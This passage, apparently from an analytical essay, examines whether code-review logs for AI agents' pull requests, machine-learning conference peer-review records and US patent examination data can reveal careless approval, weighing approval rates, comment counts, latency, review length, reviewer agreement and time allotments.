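Part of the correlation may also come from how the paper counts reviews. People usually submit a review without a verdict to leave comments, while approvals often have none. A reviewer who writes two rounds of two comments each and then approves has an approval rate of 33% and averages 1.33 comments per review. If better code needs only one such round, her approval rate rises to 50% and her average falls to 1, even though she reads as closely as before.

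The shift is also much clearer for one agent than for the others:

| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Early approval rate | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 points | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 points | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 points | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 points | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero. The samples for Codex and Cursor are so small that their intervals include both no change and a rise as large as Copilot's.

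Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, the average rises for Codex, Copilot and Devin were all between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed. But the finding is based on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the result would have been the same if the three agents had improved at a similar pace.

The log is good evidence that people approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents, at least with Copilot, but weak evidence of why. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams rotate reviewers and recheck long runs of approvals, and they regard the practical outcome as the same whatever the cause. However, the cause affects whether rotation is useful. It may help if reviewers have stopped checking the code, but if they have learned where an agent tends to go wrong, it replaces them with people who haven't.

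### Latency mistaken for review time

Yu and colleagues measured latency from the opening of the pull request to the submission of the review. The median rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late ones, but this includes any time the pull request spent waiting for a reviewer, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reviewing or became more thorough.

Latency can depend heavily on when an agent submits its work. A five-minute review at 10 a.m. counts as about an hour of latency if the pull request was opened at 9 a.m., and as about fifteen hours if it was opened at 7 p.m. the day before. For a second review of the same pull request, latency also includes the time spent revising the code.

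Yu and colleagues recognise that latency includes time in the queue, and mention a growing backlog and changes in submission times as possible causes of the longer waits. They conclude that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting code, but they had no record of active inspection and relied on the fall in comments, which has the other explanations already described. They found almost no correlation between latency and approval (0.08, which could easily be chance), so there is little sign that the longer waits led to the extra approvals.

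Latency would be just as ambiguous for research reports. A report may wait three days because its conclusion raises a hard question or because the reviewer is on holiday.

### Comments per line in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues measured how much people comment on code in leading open-source AI projects. They covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. For pull requests that had at least one human review and were merged within eight weeks, they divided the number of inline comments from people other than the author by the number of lines added or deleted. To keep a few extreme cases from dominating, they counted at most 20 comments per reviewer and 20,000 lines on any one pull request.

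They classed a pull request as AI work if it carried a visible trace of an AI tool, such as a signature that the tool adds. They put 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk into a separate group. For the rest, comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Their monthly totals also make it possible to work out the size of a typical pull request and the number of comments it received:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
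|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. Comments per line fell further, mostly because pull requests grew. Even those with no detected AI were 65% larger by June 2026. Pull requests with and without signs of AI received practically the same number of comments, so AI work received fewer comments per line entirely because its pull requests were larger.

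Which denominator is better depends on what the extra lines contain. A reviewer who gives 600 lines of new logic the attention that 366 used to get will probably miss more. But the line count also includes files that a program generated and code copied from elsewhere, which few reviewers would read line by line.

New projects with looser habits don't explain the fall. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, the rate by June 2026 was 52% of its early-2024 level for work without detected AI and 36% for AI work. The comparison is imperfect because the group without detected AI may also contain a lot of AI code. Some tools, including OpenAI's Codex command-line program, leave no trace by default.

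Reviewers also had more to read, because the median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code as in early 2024. AI reviewers may have made some comments that humans would otherwise have made, such as pointing out typos, and Bodkin and colleagues did not count AI comments.

A manager who tracked only whether somebody had reviewed each change would have missed all this. Among pull requests without detected AI, the share with at least one human review was 77% to 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. Among those with detected AI, it was 71% in June 2026, but the difference disappears when projects are weighted by team size instead of by number of pull requests. The clear exception is the bulk accounts, whose share fell from about half to 20%, though it was still 44% in the repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone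 and draw no conclusion about the accounts' use of AI.

Less discussion in reviews is some cause for concern. A 2014 study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release. The study covered code written before AI agents, and it doesn't establish how many comments per thousand lines are enough.

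### Companies where reviewers comment more

Inside companies, the arrival of AI agents seems to have had the opposite effect on comments. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms.

Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted agents with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't. They assume that both kinds of firm would otherwise have followed similar paths, and defend this by pointing out that adoption dates depend on how long steps such as security checks and legal approval take, which probably has little to do with a firm's growth.

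AI coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished tasks rose little, if at all, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, comments increased, and a larger share of changes needed revision. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the findings, review times rose by 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

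*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain from AI-written code. Across four app marketplaces, it finds a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that in the updated paper, after firms adopted agents, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Earlier that week, Woodruff had argued in an essay that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

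The update divides the delay into two parts. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the "active review" that followed took 58.5% longer. Even the second figure may not be review time as defined here. GitHub doesn't record how long anyone spends reading, so a measure based on its records probably runs from a reviewer's first response to the final approval. It would then include the time the author took to revise the code, and more changes now need revision.

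The extra comments are better evidence of scrutiny. Larger changes don't explain them, because in the November version lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%. But worse code could explain them, because a reviewer who reads as closely as before will comment more when the code has more problems.

The November version also includes the closest thing to an outcome measure in any of these logs, the number of bug reports per developer. Woodruff reports that this number didn't change significantly after adoption, which is mildly reassuring because much more code was arriving. But Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for this kind of software are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages.

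These results conflict less with Yu and colleagues' than they seem to. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted agents with firms that hadn't, whereas Yu and colleagues followed people who were already reviewing agents' code. Scrutiny could jump when a firm adopts agents and then decline, and an average over all the months after adoption could hide the decline. Company reviewers are also paid, while many open-source reviewers are volunteers.

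Reviewers' familiarity with the code may also matter. According to Woodruff, 82.8% of the reviews at these firms came from someone who already knew the code. When an agent designs and runs a new experiment, there may be no reviewer who already knows the code.

Firms also have a growing reason to want quicker approvals. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff points out that approval times would fall whether a firm made changes easier to understand or just approved more of them unread.

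### The same approval rates with more or fewer missed flaws

None of these logs records which approved changes were flawed, so a trend can mean the opposite of what it seems to. Suppose 40% of the work reviewers see is sound, and they approve 60% of the sound work and 10% of the flawed work. Their overall approval rate is 30%, close to the starting rate in Yu and colleagues' data.

The approval rate can reach 37%, about where they ended, in at least two ways. If the agents improve until 54% of their work is sound and the reviewers judge it as before, responsiveness to quality stays at 50 points and fewer flaws get through. If the agents don't improve but the reviewers start to approve 21% of the flawed work, responsiveness drops to 39 points and about twice as many flaws get through.

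With code, researchers could find out which had happened. They could take the changes each reviewer approved early and late, and count how many in each group later had to be undone or repaired. Chen and Stratton's bug reports are a start, but they cover whole firms and can't be matched to individual approvals. Yu and colleagues recommend that teams show reviewers their own approval rates next to data on later defects. A team that reviews claims about deception could calculate approval rates right away, but it might wait years for data on defects.

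## Records of scientific peer review: hours, length, questions and scores

Referees of scientific papers judge research claims and rarely have known answers to check them against. Peer-review records therefore resemble the forty reports about deception more than code-review logs do. ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read many of the reviews, scores and decisions.

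These conferences reject most submissions (NeurIPS accepted about a quarter in 2021), so a referee who approved every paper unread would soon stand out. A careless referee there is more likely to give a lukewarm score and a few vague comments.

### Hours spent

Editors can see when a referee's report arrives but not how long it took, so they have to ask. *How to peer review a manuscript* (Moher, 2025) cites a survey by Yankauer in which 234 reviewers for the *American Journal of Public Health* reported a median of 2.4 hours per review. The researcher's four minutes per report is much less, but the comparison is limited because journal referees review work by strangers.

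In *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?*, published in JAMA, Black, van Rooyen and colleagues (1998) compared the time reviewers spent with the quality of their reviews. Editors and authors rated reviews written for the medical journal BMJ. Ratings rose with time spent up to about three hours, but not beyond.

Such ratings depend on what the referee wrote down, and a fourth hour of checks that find nothing wrong may add nothing to the report. The plateau may therefore mark the point where extra work stops improving the report, even though a referee who continues may still find errors. Hours also depend on expertise, since someone new to a topic may need five hours to understand what an expert understands in one.

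The time a review takes to come back is not a reliable measure of how long the reviewer spent on it. An early version of the study, in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, found that reviews from North America received higher ratings but took six days longer on average to reach the journal in London, probably because of the post.

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen rounds of conference reviewing, and only the NeurIPS 2021 form had a field for hours spent. In 2020, ICLR asked referees how thoroughly they had read the paper and whether they had checked the derivations and experiments, but it dropped these questions the next year. Referees can easily inflate such answers, especially when the organisers know who gave them.

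The NeurIPS 2021 review form also let referees admit that they had not checked a paper carefully. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran the conference that year, reprint the form in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Choosing 3 out of 5 for confidence meant that a referee was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Organisers could start with these scores to find out which approvals involved checking. However, the scale combines checking with familiarity and certainty, so a careful referee from a neighbouring field might also choose 3.

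Late reports show faint signs of haste. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who ran NeurIPS in 2014, compared reports from before and after the deadline. Late reports were about 4% shorter and slightly less confident, and they gave papers higher scores. Hurried approval would produce this pattern, but the differences were only around 5%, far too small to identify a careless individual. Some late reviewers had also received their papers late.

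### Length and the 947-word threshold

The best-known claim about review length is that papers with longer reviews later receive more citations. Maddi and Miotti (2024) reported this after studying 57,482 publications with review reports on Publons, a website where referees record their work. They weighted the sample to resemble 12.3 million articles in a large database, and reported that the increase in citations began at about 947 words, or a page and a half. They explain the increase by saying that longer reports ask for more revisions, which make the papers better.

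Longer referee reports could go with more citations even if the reports did not improve the papers. Journals with high impact factors tend to get longer reports, and their papers attract more citations anyway. Referees may also write more about topics that interest them, and those topics may interest later authors too. The study covers only published papers, so it would miss a long report that exposed a fatal error and kept a paper from ever being published.

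The length of a review, like the number of comments on code, depends partly on how many faults there are to describe. Suppose a referee spends three hours on each of two papers. One has two small problems and gets a 300-word review, while the other has twelve and gets 1,200 words. A manager judging effort by length would conclude that the referee worked four times as hard on the weaker paper. But the number of faults can't easily explain Maddi's result, because weak papers should attract fewer citations.

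Direct comparisons find a weak link between the length of a review and its quality. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used AI models to rate 4,334 reviews from two conferences. In results the paper calls preliminary, length correlated at about 0.3 with a review's correctness, less than 0.2 with how well it supported its claims, and about −0.1 with its completeness. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), newly recruited junior reviewers wrote considerably longer reviews than regular reviewers did, although they rated their own expertise lower.

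Ratings of review quality are unreliable. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) found that people who rated the same reviews disagreed 28% to 32% of the time and gave higher marks to reviews padded with useless text. If referees who spent longer also wrote more, the same bias could explain some of the link between hours and ratings in the study by Black and colleagues.

### Six measures of a review's text

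Kuznetsov and colleagues tried to measure more than length. They used two measures for each of three qualities, one cheap to compute and one that relies on a large language model:

| Quality | Cheaper measure (median) | Measure using a language model (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Length (about 2,500 characters) | Number of separate points (11) |
| Usefulness to authors | Number of requests (4) | How easily authors could act on the points (2.5 out of 5) |
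| Grounding in the paper | References to specific sections, figures, lines and so on (2) | How clearly the points refer to parts of the paper (3 out of 5) |

They put each of the six measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them into a score. They scored about 1,000 reviews from each round of ICLR from 2018 to 2025, NeurIPS from 2021 to 2025, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology. On 100 reviews that people had also rated, the score's correlation with their ratings was between 0.5 and 0.8.

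Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the median score of reviews, although many researchers believe that reviews have got worse as conferences have grown. The median rose slightly at ICLR in 2021 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025, and the lowest-scoring tenth of reviews didn't get steadily worse.

They offer several explanations besides the possibility that quality held up. Reviews may have been better before the public records begin, or may have declined in ways the measures miss. Growth in the number of reviews could also, by itself, make quality seem to fall. If 5% of reviews had always been bad, ICLR would have produced about 140 bad ones in 2018 and more than 1,700 in 2025, and many more authors would have had one to complain about.

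The averages may also look better than they should because not all reviews are published. ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers, but NeurIPS does so only if the authors agree, and ACL Rolling Review releases only reviews of accepted papers whose referees consent. At ICLR the median score was almost the same for accepted and rejected papers (0.24 and 0.23), so acceptance may make little difference to the score, but nobody outside the conferences can check the withheld reviews.

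The lowest score, zero, went to a 2019 ICLR review. The referee gave the paper a marginal accept, wrote "I will add it tomorrow", and never did. A word count would have caught this review. But Kuznetsov and colleagues read the lowest-scoring 1% of reviews and found that most were genuine. Some of the rest were honest refusals from referees who lacked the expertise, so an editor who treated the whole bottom 1% as rubber stamps would be wrong in most cases.

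None of the six measures tests whether a comment is right. A referee could score well without following the argument by asking for more detail in Table 3, another baseline in Section 5 and a clearer Figure 2. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that people could game the score, and advise against using it to detect poor reviews. The score could also stay steady while some referees pass off AI-written reviews as their own.

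### Questions that could change the verdict

Review forms influence how many questions referees ask. Until 2021 ICLR gave referees a single text box, but its recent forms have a separate field for questions, and NeurIPS forms have had one since 2022. Having a separate field encourages referees to write something even when nothing is unclear. Counting only the questions in that field also misses those asked elsewhere in the review. For *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) checked 100 reviews by hand and often found questions under weaknesses and sometimes under strengths.

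The number of questions in a review is weak evidence of scrutiny now that AI can write them. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) extracted 155,931 questions from 46,748 human reviews for ICLR 2025, or about 3.3 per review. They then used Gemma 3, a fairly small open AI model, to review the same 11,560 papers, and it generated about ten questions per paper.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the questions by type. Deep questions asked for causes or reasons, and integrative questions required the authors to connect several parts of the work. Gemma's share of deep questions was about 6 percentage points higher than the referees', and its share of integrative questions was 13.5 points higher. The referees more often asked questions that pointed to a specific improvement. Another AI step assigned the labels, and its depth labels matched a human check only 71% of the time, so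 the smaller differences are uncertain.

Sharma and colleagues used stricter tests. Experts who had read each paper in full gave a question one point if answering it took real thought, another if it drew on specific evidence in the paper, and a third if it concerned the paper's content. "What if we increase the depth of the neural network?" fails the last test because it would fit almost any paper in the field. Human questions averaged 1.57 points out of 3, compared with 0.80 for questions from OpenAI's o3 and 0.60 for those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today's models are much stronger and may do better.

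The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI asks better questions because they measured different things. The question "How do the assumptions behind the method affect its robustness across settings?" would score well on Yang and colleagues' measure because it sounds deep and connects several topics. It could get no credit on Sharma and colleagues' measure if the paper had already dealt with the point or if the question cited nothing in the paper.

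A more practical test of a reviewer's question is whether any answer to it would change the verdict. For the claim "this training method reduces deception", a reviewer might ask, "Did the score also fall on deception tests written after training ended?" If it didn't, the model may only have learned to recognise the old tests, and the reviewer should reject the claim as stated.

Two simple checks can find some of the empty questions. The first is whether the paper already contains the answer. People who checked referees' questions for *ReviewScore* (2025) found that it did for 26.4% of them. The referee may not have read the relevant passage, or it may have been hard to find. The second check is whether questions repeat across different papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 papers. The phrase "how does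 the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of them, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. A manager could run the same search on one reviewer's questions over several months, although good reviewers also have standard questions.

Score changes after the authors reply may be more informative than the referees' questions. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that evasive or generic replies tend to leave scores unchanged, while clarifications backed by evidence can raise them, which suggests that some referees weigh the answers. But replies that simply agreed or disagreed could also raise scores, and the other referees' average score was among the most important predictors of a change. A referee who raises a score may therefore have learned something from the reply or may only have moved towards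 the group.

Better comments don't necessarily lead to different verdicts. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system gave some referees feedback on their reviews. In Yang and colleagues' summary, the feedback made comments more specific and easier for authors to act on. Yet referees chosen to receive feedback changed their scores no more than the others did. Only 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews, according to Baumann and colleagues, so the trial could have missed a small effect on scores.

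### Two committees, the same papers

Editors could also judge referees by their verdicts. Callaham and Waeckerle tested this at a medical journal, in a study presented in a Peer Review Congress abstract. Editors had rated 2,220 reviews from 1 to 5. Among the 151 referees with at least six rated reviews, a referee's average rating correlated with their acceptance rate (0.41) and with how well their recommendations matched the editors' final decisions (0.37). Each measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in average ratings, and Callaham and Waeckerle concluded that such statistics can't replace the editors' own ratings.

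Two experiments at NeurIPS come closer to measuring how reviewers respond to quality. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers chose about a tenth of submissions at random and sent each to two committees that worked separately. In 2021 the committees didn't know about the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
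| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The 2021 figure for disagreement counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them it is 26.6%.

The committees clearly responded to something in the papers. In 2021 a committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other accepted, but only 15% of those that the other didn't accept. This 34-point difference is an apparent gap, like the one the manager gets from a fallible second reader, and shared preferences, such as a liking for fashionable topics, may have inflated it.

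Much of the disagreement came from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence divided the 2014 scores into a part that a paper's referees shared, a part due to each referee's general harshness, and a personal part that reflected one referee's view of one paper. After they removed harshness, the shared and personal parts were equally large. When they simulated a conference with three referees per paper and scores like these, a second committee accepted only about 63% of the papers that the first one accepted, even though no simulated referee skipped any work.

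In 2021, the two committees reached different decisions on 203 papers, and senior committee members gave feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of their answers, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they supported their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Replying was voluntary, and members of both committees replied for only 18 papers.

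The committees sometimes disagreed because one had missed something serious, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the conference considered their flaws fatal. A committee usually had about four referees and a senior member to oversee them, so several people can review a paper and still miss an error serious enough to reject it. The experiment can't show how often both committees missed such an error.

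The committees agreed even less about rare problems. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common. Similarly, a manager who relies on one reviewer to spot unusual dangers in a report could miss some that another reviewer would flag.

There is little sign that this noise has increased as the conferences have grown. The 2021 results resemble those of 2014, although submissions had risen more than fivefold. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to estimate how often a second committee would have reversed ICLR's decisions between 2017 and 2025, and found no robust trend. Huang's model appears to overstate consistency somewhat compared with the 2021 experiment.

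### Agreement without scrutiny

Two reviewers who approve everything unread agree on every item. Two who each approve 90% of reports at random will agree 82% of the time, more often than the NeurIPS committees, which agreed on 77% of papers. Raw agreement therefore means little unless it is compared with the agreement expected by chance, which is high when approval rates are high.

Agreement well above chance can still come from a shared bad rule, as with the two readers who judged reports only by the writing. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by the number of references.

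Copying also creates agreement. ICLR referees see one another's scores before settling on their own, and Huang notes that disagreement falls by about 9% to 10% after the authors reply. At ICLR 2020, all the referees gave the same final score to 24% of papers, compared with 19% in Huang's model, partly because the model leaves out referees moving their scores towards each other's. Readers can't tell from the final scores alone whether four referees reached the same view independently or three followed the fourth. A log of each referee's first score, submitted before seeing the others, would help to distinguish the two cases.

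AI reviewers are especially prone to agreement of this kind. In Baumann and colleagues' test on 60 papers, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A second AI approval may therefore add much less independent checking than someone reading the log would assume.

### What the ICLR 2026 scores predict

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted real acceptance decisions. A detection program had labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, and 8,015 papers had at least one review of each kind. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

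The area chairs, who oversee the referees and recommend decisions, could see the human referees' scores. Scores will predict decisions that are partly based on them, whether or not they reflect a paper's quality, so this doesn't show that the human referees were better judges. Across 28,476 earlier ICLR papers, Huang predicted decisions with an AUC of 0.933 from little more than the average score and the year.

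The number of reviews also affects how well scores predict decisions. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so a paper with one AI review had about three human ones. Suppose all four scores were random noise of the same size, unrelated to the papers, and the area chair accepted the 30% of papers with the highest average scores. The three human scores together would predict the decisions with an AUC of about 0.93, compared with about 0.74 for the single AI score, only because there are more of them.

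The real gap may still reflect better human judgement. Area chairs may have given less weight to reviews they found superficial, and they may have been right to. But they may also have discounted reviews simply for looking AI-written, and the AUC would be the same in both cases.

A fairer comparison needs an outcome that the scores didn't help to decide. Cortes and Lawrence used citation counts from seven years after the 2014 conference. Among accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores received more citations. They concluded that the referees had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. However, accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to find. Citations also measure influence, not correctness. A paper falsely claiming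 that a training method reduces deception could be cited hundreds of times before anyone tested the claim properly.

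## Patent examination: what happened when reviewers were given less time

Referees decide how long to spend on a paper, so a link between hours and quality may only mean that conscientious people work longer and also write better reviews. Cutting the same reviewers' time and seeing how their verdicts change would be more informative. The US Patent and Trademark Office does something close to this whenever it promotes an examiner, because promoted examiners get less time for each application.

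A patent examiner judges whether an invention is new and not obvious. Courts can later strike down a patent that fails this test, but only a small fraction of applications lead to a lawsuit. Most examiners therefore never learn whether a particular grant was a mistake.

### The examiner's task and the hours allotted

The examiner searches the prior art (earlier patents, applications and publications) and compares it with the applicant's claims. To reject a claim as not new, she needs one earlier document that covers all of it. Obviousness rejections take the most time. She has to start from a document that covers part of the claim, find others that supply the rest, and explain why an ordinary specialist would have combined them. Her first decision usually rejects at least some claims. The applicant then narrows the claims or disputes the rejection, and she decides again.

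The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can state a reason to reject it. An examiner who stops searching early will therefore grant some patents that a longer search would have blocked.

The office allots hours to each application based on its technology and the examiner's pay grade. Examiners earn credits, known as counts, for a first decision and for closing a case. They have quotas to meet every two weeks and every quarter, and can lose their jobs if they keep missing them. Each promotion cuts the allotted hours by roughly 10% to 15%. For an application on compound tools, one of the simplest fields, an examiner at grade GS-7, near the bottom of the scale, gets 19.7 hours, while an examiner at GS-14 gets 10.2.

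### The same examiner before and after promotion

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to study the effect of review time. They collected 1.4 million applications that the office received from March 2001 onward and had decided by July 2012, and matched them to personnel records for about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions across grades, so lasting differences in leniency between examiners can't explain the results.

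The table gives the hours allotted to applications on artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the changes from grade GS-7 across all fields. The last column covers US patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, and it adjusts for examiners' experience.

| Grade | Hours per AI application | Change in grant rate | Change in grant rate, allowing for years of experience | Change in share of patents that Europe and Japan both granted |
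|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points | −2.4 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 | −5.6 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 | −6.3 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 | −6.5 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 | −7.0 |

As promotions cut examiners' allotted hours by about half, the grant rate rose by between 10 and 19 percentage points, against an overall average of 68%. The lower estimate controls for experience, which Frakes and Wasserman could separate from promotion because many examiners stay at one grade for years. The grant rates of these examiners eventually fall. From the ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's rate is over 5 points lower than on arrival at that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners slowly get better at building rejections, until the next promotion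 takes away some of the time they need to do so.

Two measures of the examiners' work moved in the expected direction. Obviousness rejections fell by 5 points as a share of all rejections, from an average of about 45%, while the other types levelled off. Examiners contributed an average of 55% of the prior art listed in the patents they granted, and this share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 points after allowing for experience. The share is a crude measure of searching, because it also depends on how much prior art the applicant lists and leaves out rejected applications.

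Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as those at the GS-7 pay grade, the patent office's grant rate would be about 14 percentage points lower and it would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

### Whether the extra patents were weaker

A higher grant rate could be an improvement if junior examiners reject too many good applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. In 44% of cases, both foreign offices also granted a patent. Patents that an examiner issued at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval from both than those the same examiner issued at GS-7.

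Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 58 of every 100 applications, and 49% of those patents also succeed in Europe and Japan. All three offices then accept about 28. At GS-14 she grants 68, of which 42% succeed abroad, or again about 28. On these rough numbers, both foreign offices would grant almost none of the ten extra patents, so those patents may have been weak.

The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 points, and at 3 points a fair number of the extra patents would have succeeded abroad. The calculation assumes that applicants who file abroad saw the same rise in US grants as everyone else. Frakes and Wasserman conclude only that the extra patents were of below-average quality, not that each one was invalid.

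The foreign offices can be wrong too, like the manager's second reader, so their decisions are an imperfect check on the American ones. But their errors could create this pattern only if they varied with the American examiner's pay grade, and there is no obvious reason they would.

### What else changes with a promotion

The design rules out several other explanations fairly well. Examiners did not receive visibly different applications after promotion, since the share with earlier foreign filings stayed flat and the share from large companies hardly changed. Higher pay is an unlikely cause because examiners also get raises within a grade, where their allotted hours stay the same and grant rates eventually fall. The office also does not seem to promote people for being lenient, since those who rose fastest tended to grant less.

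Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as a cause of the higher grant rate. A more senior colleague must approve the decisions of examiners up to GS-13. An examiner with partial signing authority can issue first decisions alone, and at GS-14 she can sign everything. The grant rate also rose at the earlier promotions, which don't formally change supervision, but supervisors may check an examiner's work less as they come to trust her. Frakes and Wasserman accept that possibility, in which case their results would show examiners taking advantage of weaker oversight.

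They think less time is a better explanation than less supervision, partly because obviousness rejections fell most. This argument is not very strong, since an examiner who wanted to do less work would also drop the most laborious part first. The fall in grant rates in the years after a promotion is better evidence, because supervision could explain it only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually became stricter again. However, the pattern at GS-12 and GS-13 comes mainly from examiners who waited a long time for promotion, and they may not be typical.

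The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Patent Quality Assurance Practices* (2015) describes an October 2010 agreement that let examiners at GS-12 and GS-13 receive credit for preliminary decisions before anyone had reviewed them. For about the last two years of the data, promotion to GS-12 therefore brought earlier credit as well as fewer hours, although Frakes and Wasserman write that, to their knowledge, promotion does not change how examiners earn credits. The earlier credit can't account for the rises at lower grades.

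The study also has no record of how many hours examiners actually spent on each application, so it measures the effect of a smaller time allotment together with whatever examiners did to cope with it.

### Different examiners, different grant rates

Supervisors assign applications more or less at random among the examiners in a unit, who all work in the same field. Some examiners specialise, but the assignment has little to do with whether an application deserves a patent. If two examiners in a unit have very different grant rates over several hundred cases, the difference probably comes from the examiners. A grant rate is therefore a better measure of the reviewer than the approval rates in the manager's log, where one person may receive routine reruns and another the contentious claims.

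Frakes and Wasserman, in *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, describe growing concern that whether a patent is granted depends partly on which examiner reviews the application. Lemley and Sampat studied 10,000 applications from January 2001 and found that more experienced examiners granted patents more often. According to the 2017 study, much of this pattern comes from promotions and from the year an examiner was hired, because those who joined in the 1990s were more lenient throughout their careers.

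An examiner's grant rate therefore reflects her grade and when she trained, as well as her diligence. Suppose one examiner grants 60% of applications and another grants 75%. The second may be careless, or may be a GS-14 doing what she can with half the time per application. The first may also be rejecting good applications.

Chance also makes examiners' grant rates differ. Examiners complete about 73 decisions a year on average, so the observed rates of two examiners with identical standards and a true grant rate of 68% would differ by more than 15 points in about one year in twenty.

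### Work bunched at deadlines

The patent office tracked examiners' output closely, and examiners adjusted to how it counted their work. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) found that examiners finished nearly half of their first decisions immediately before a deadline.

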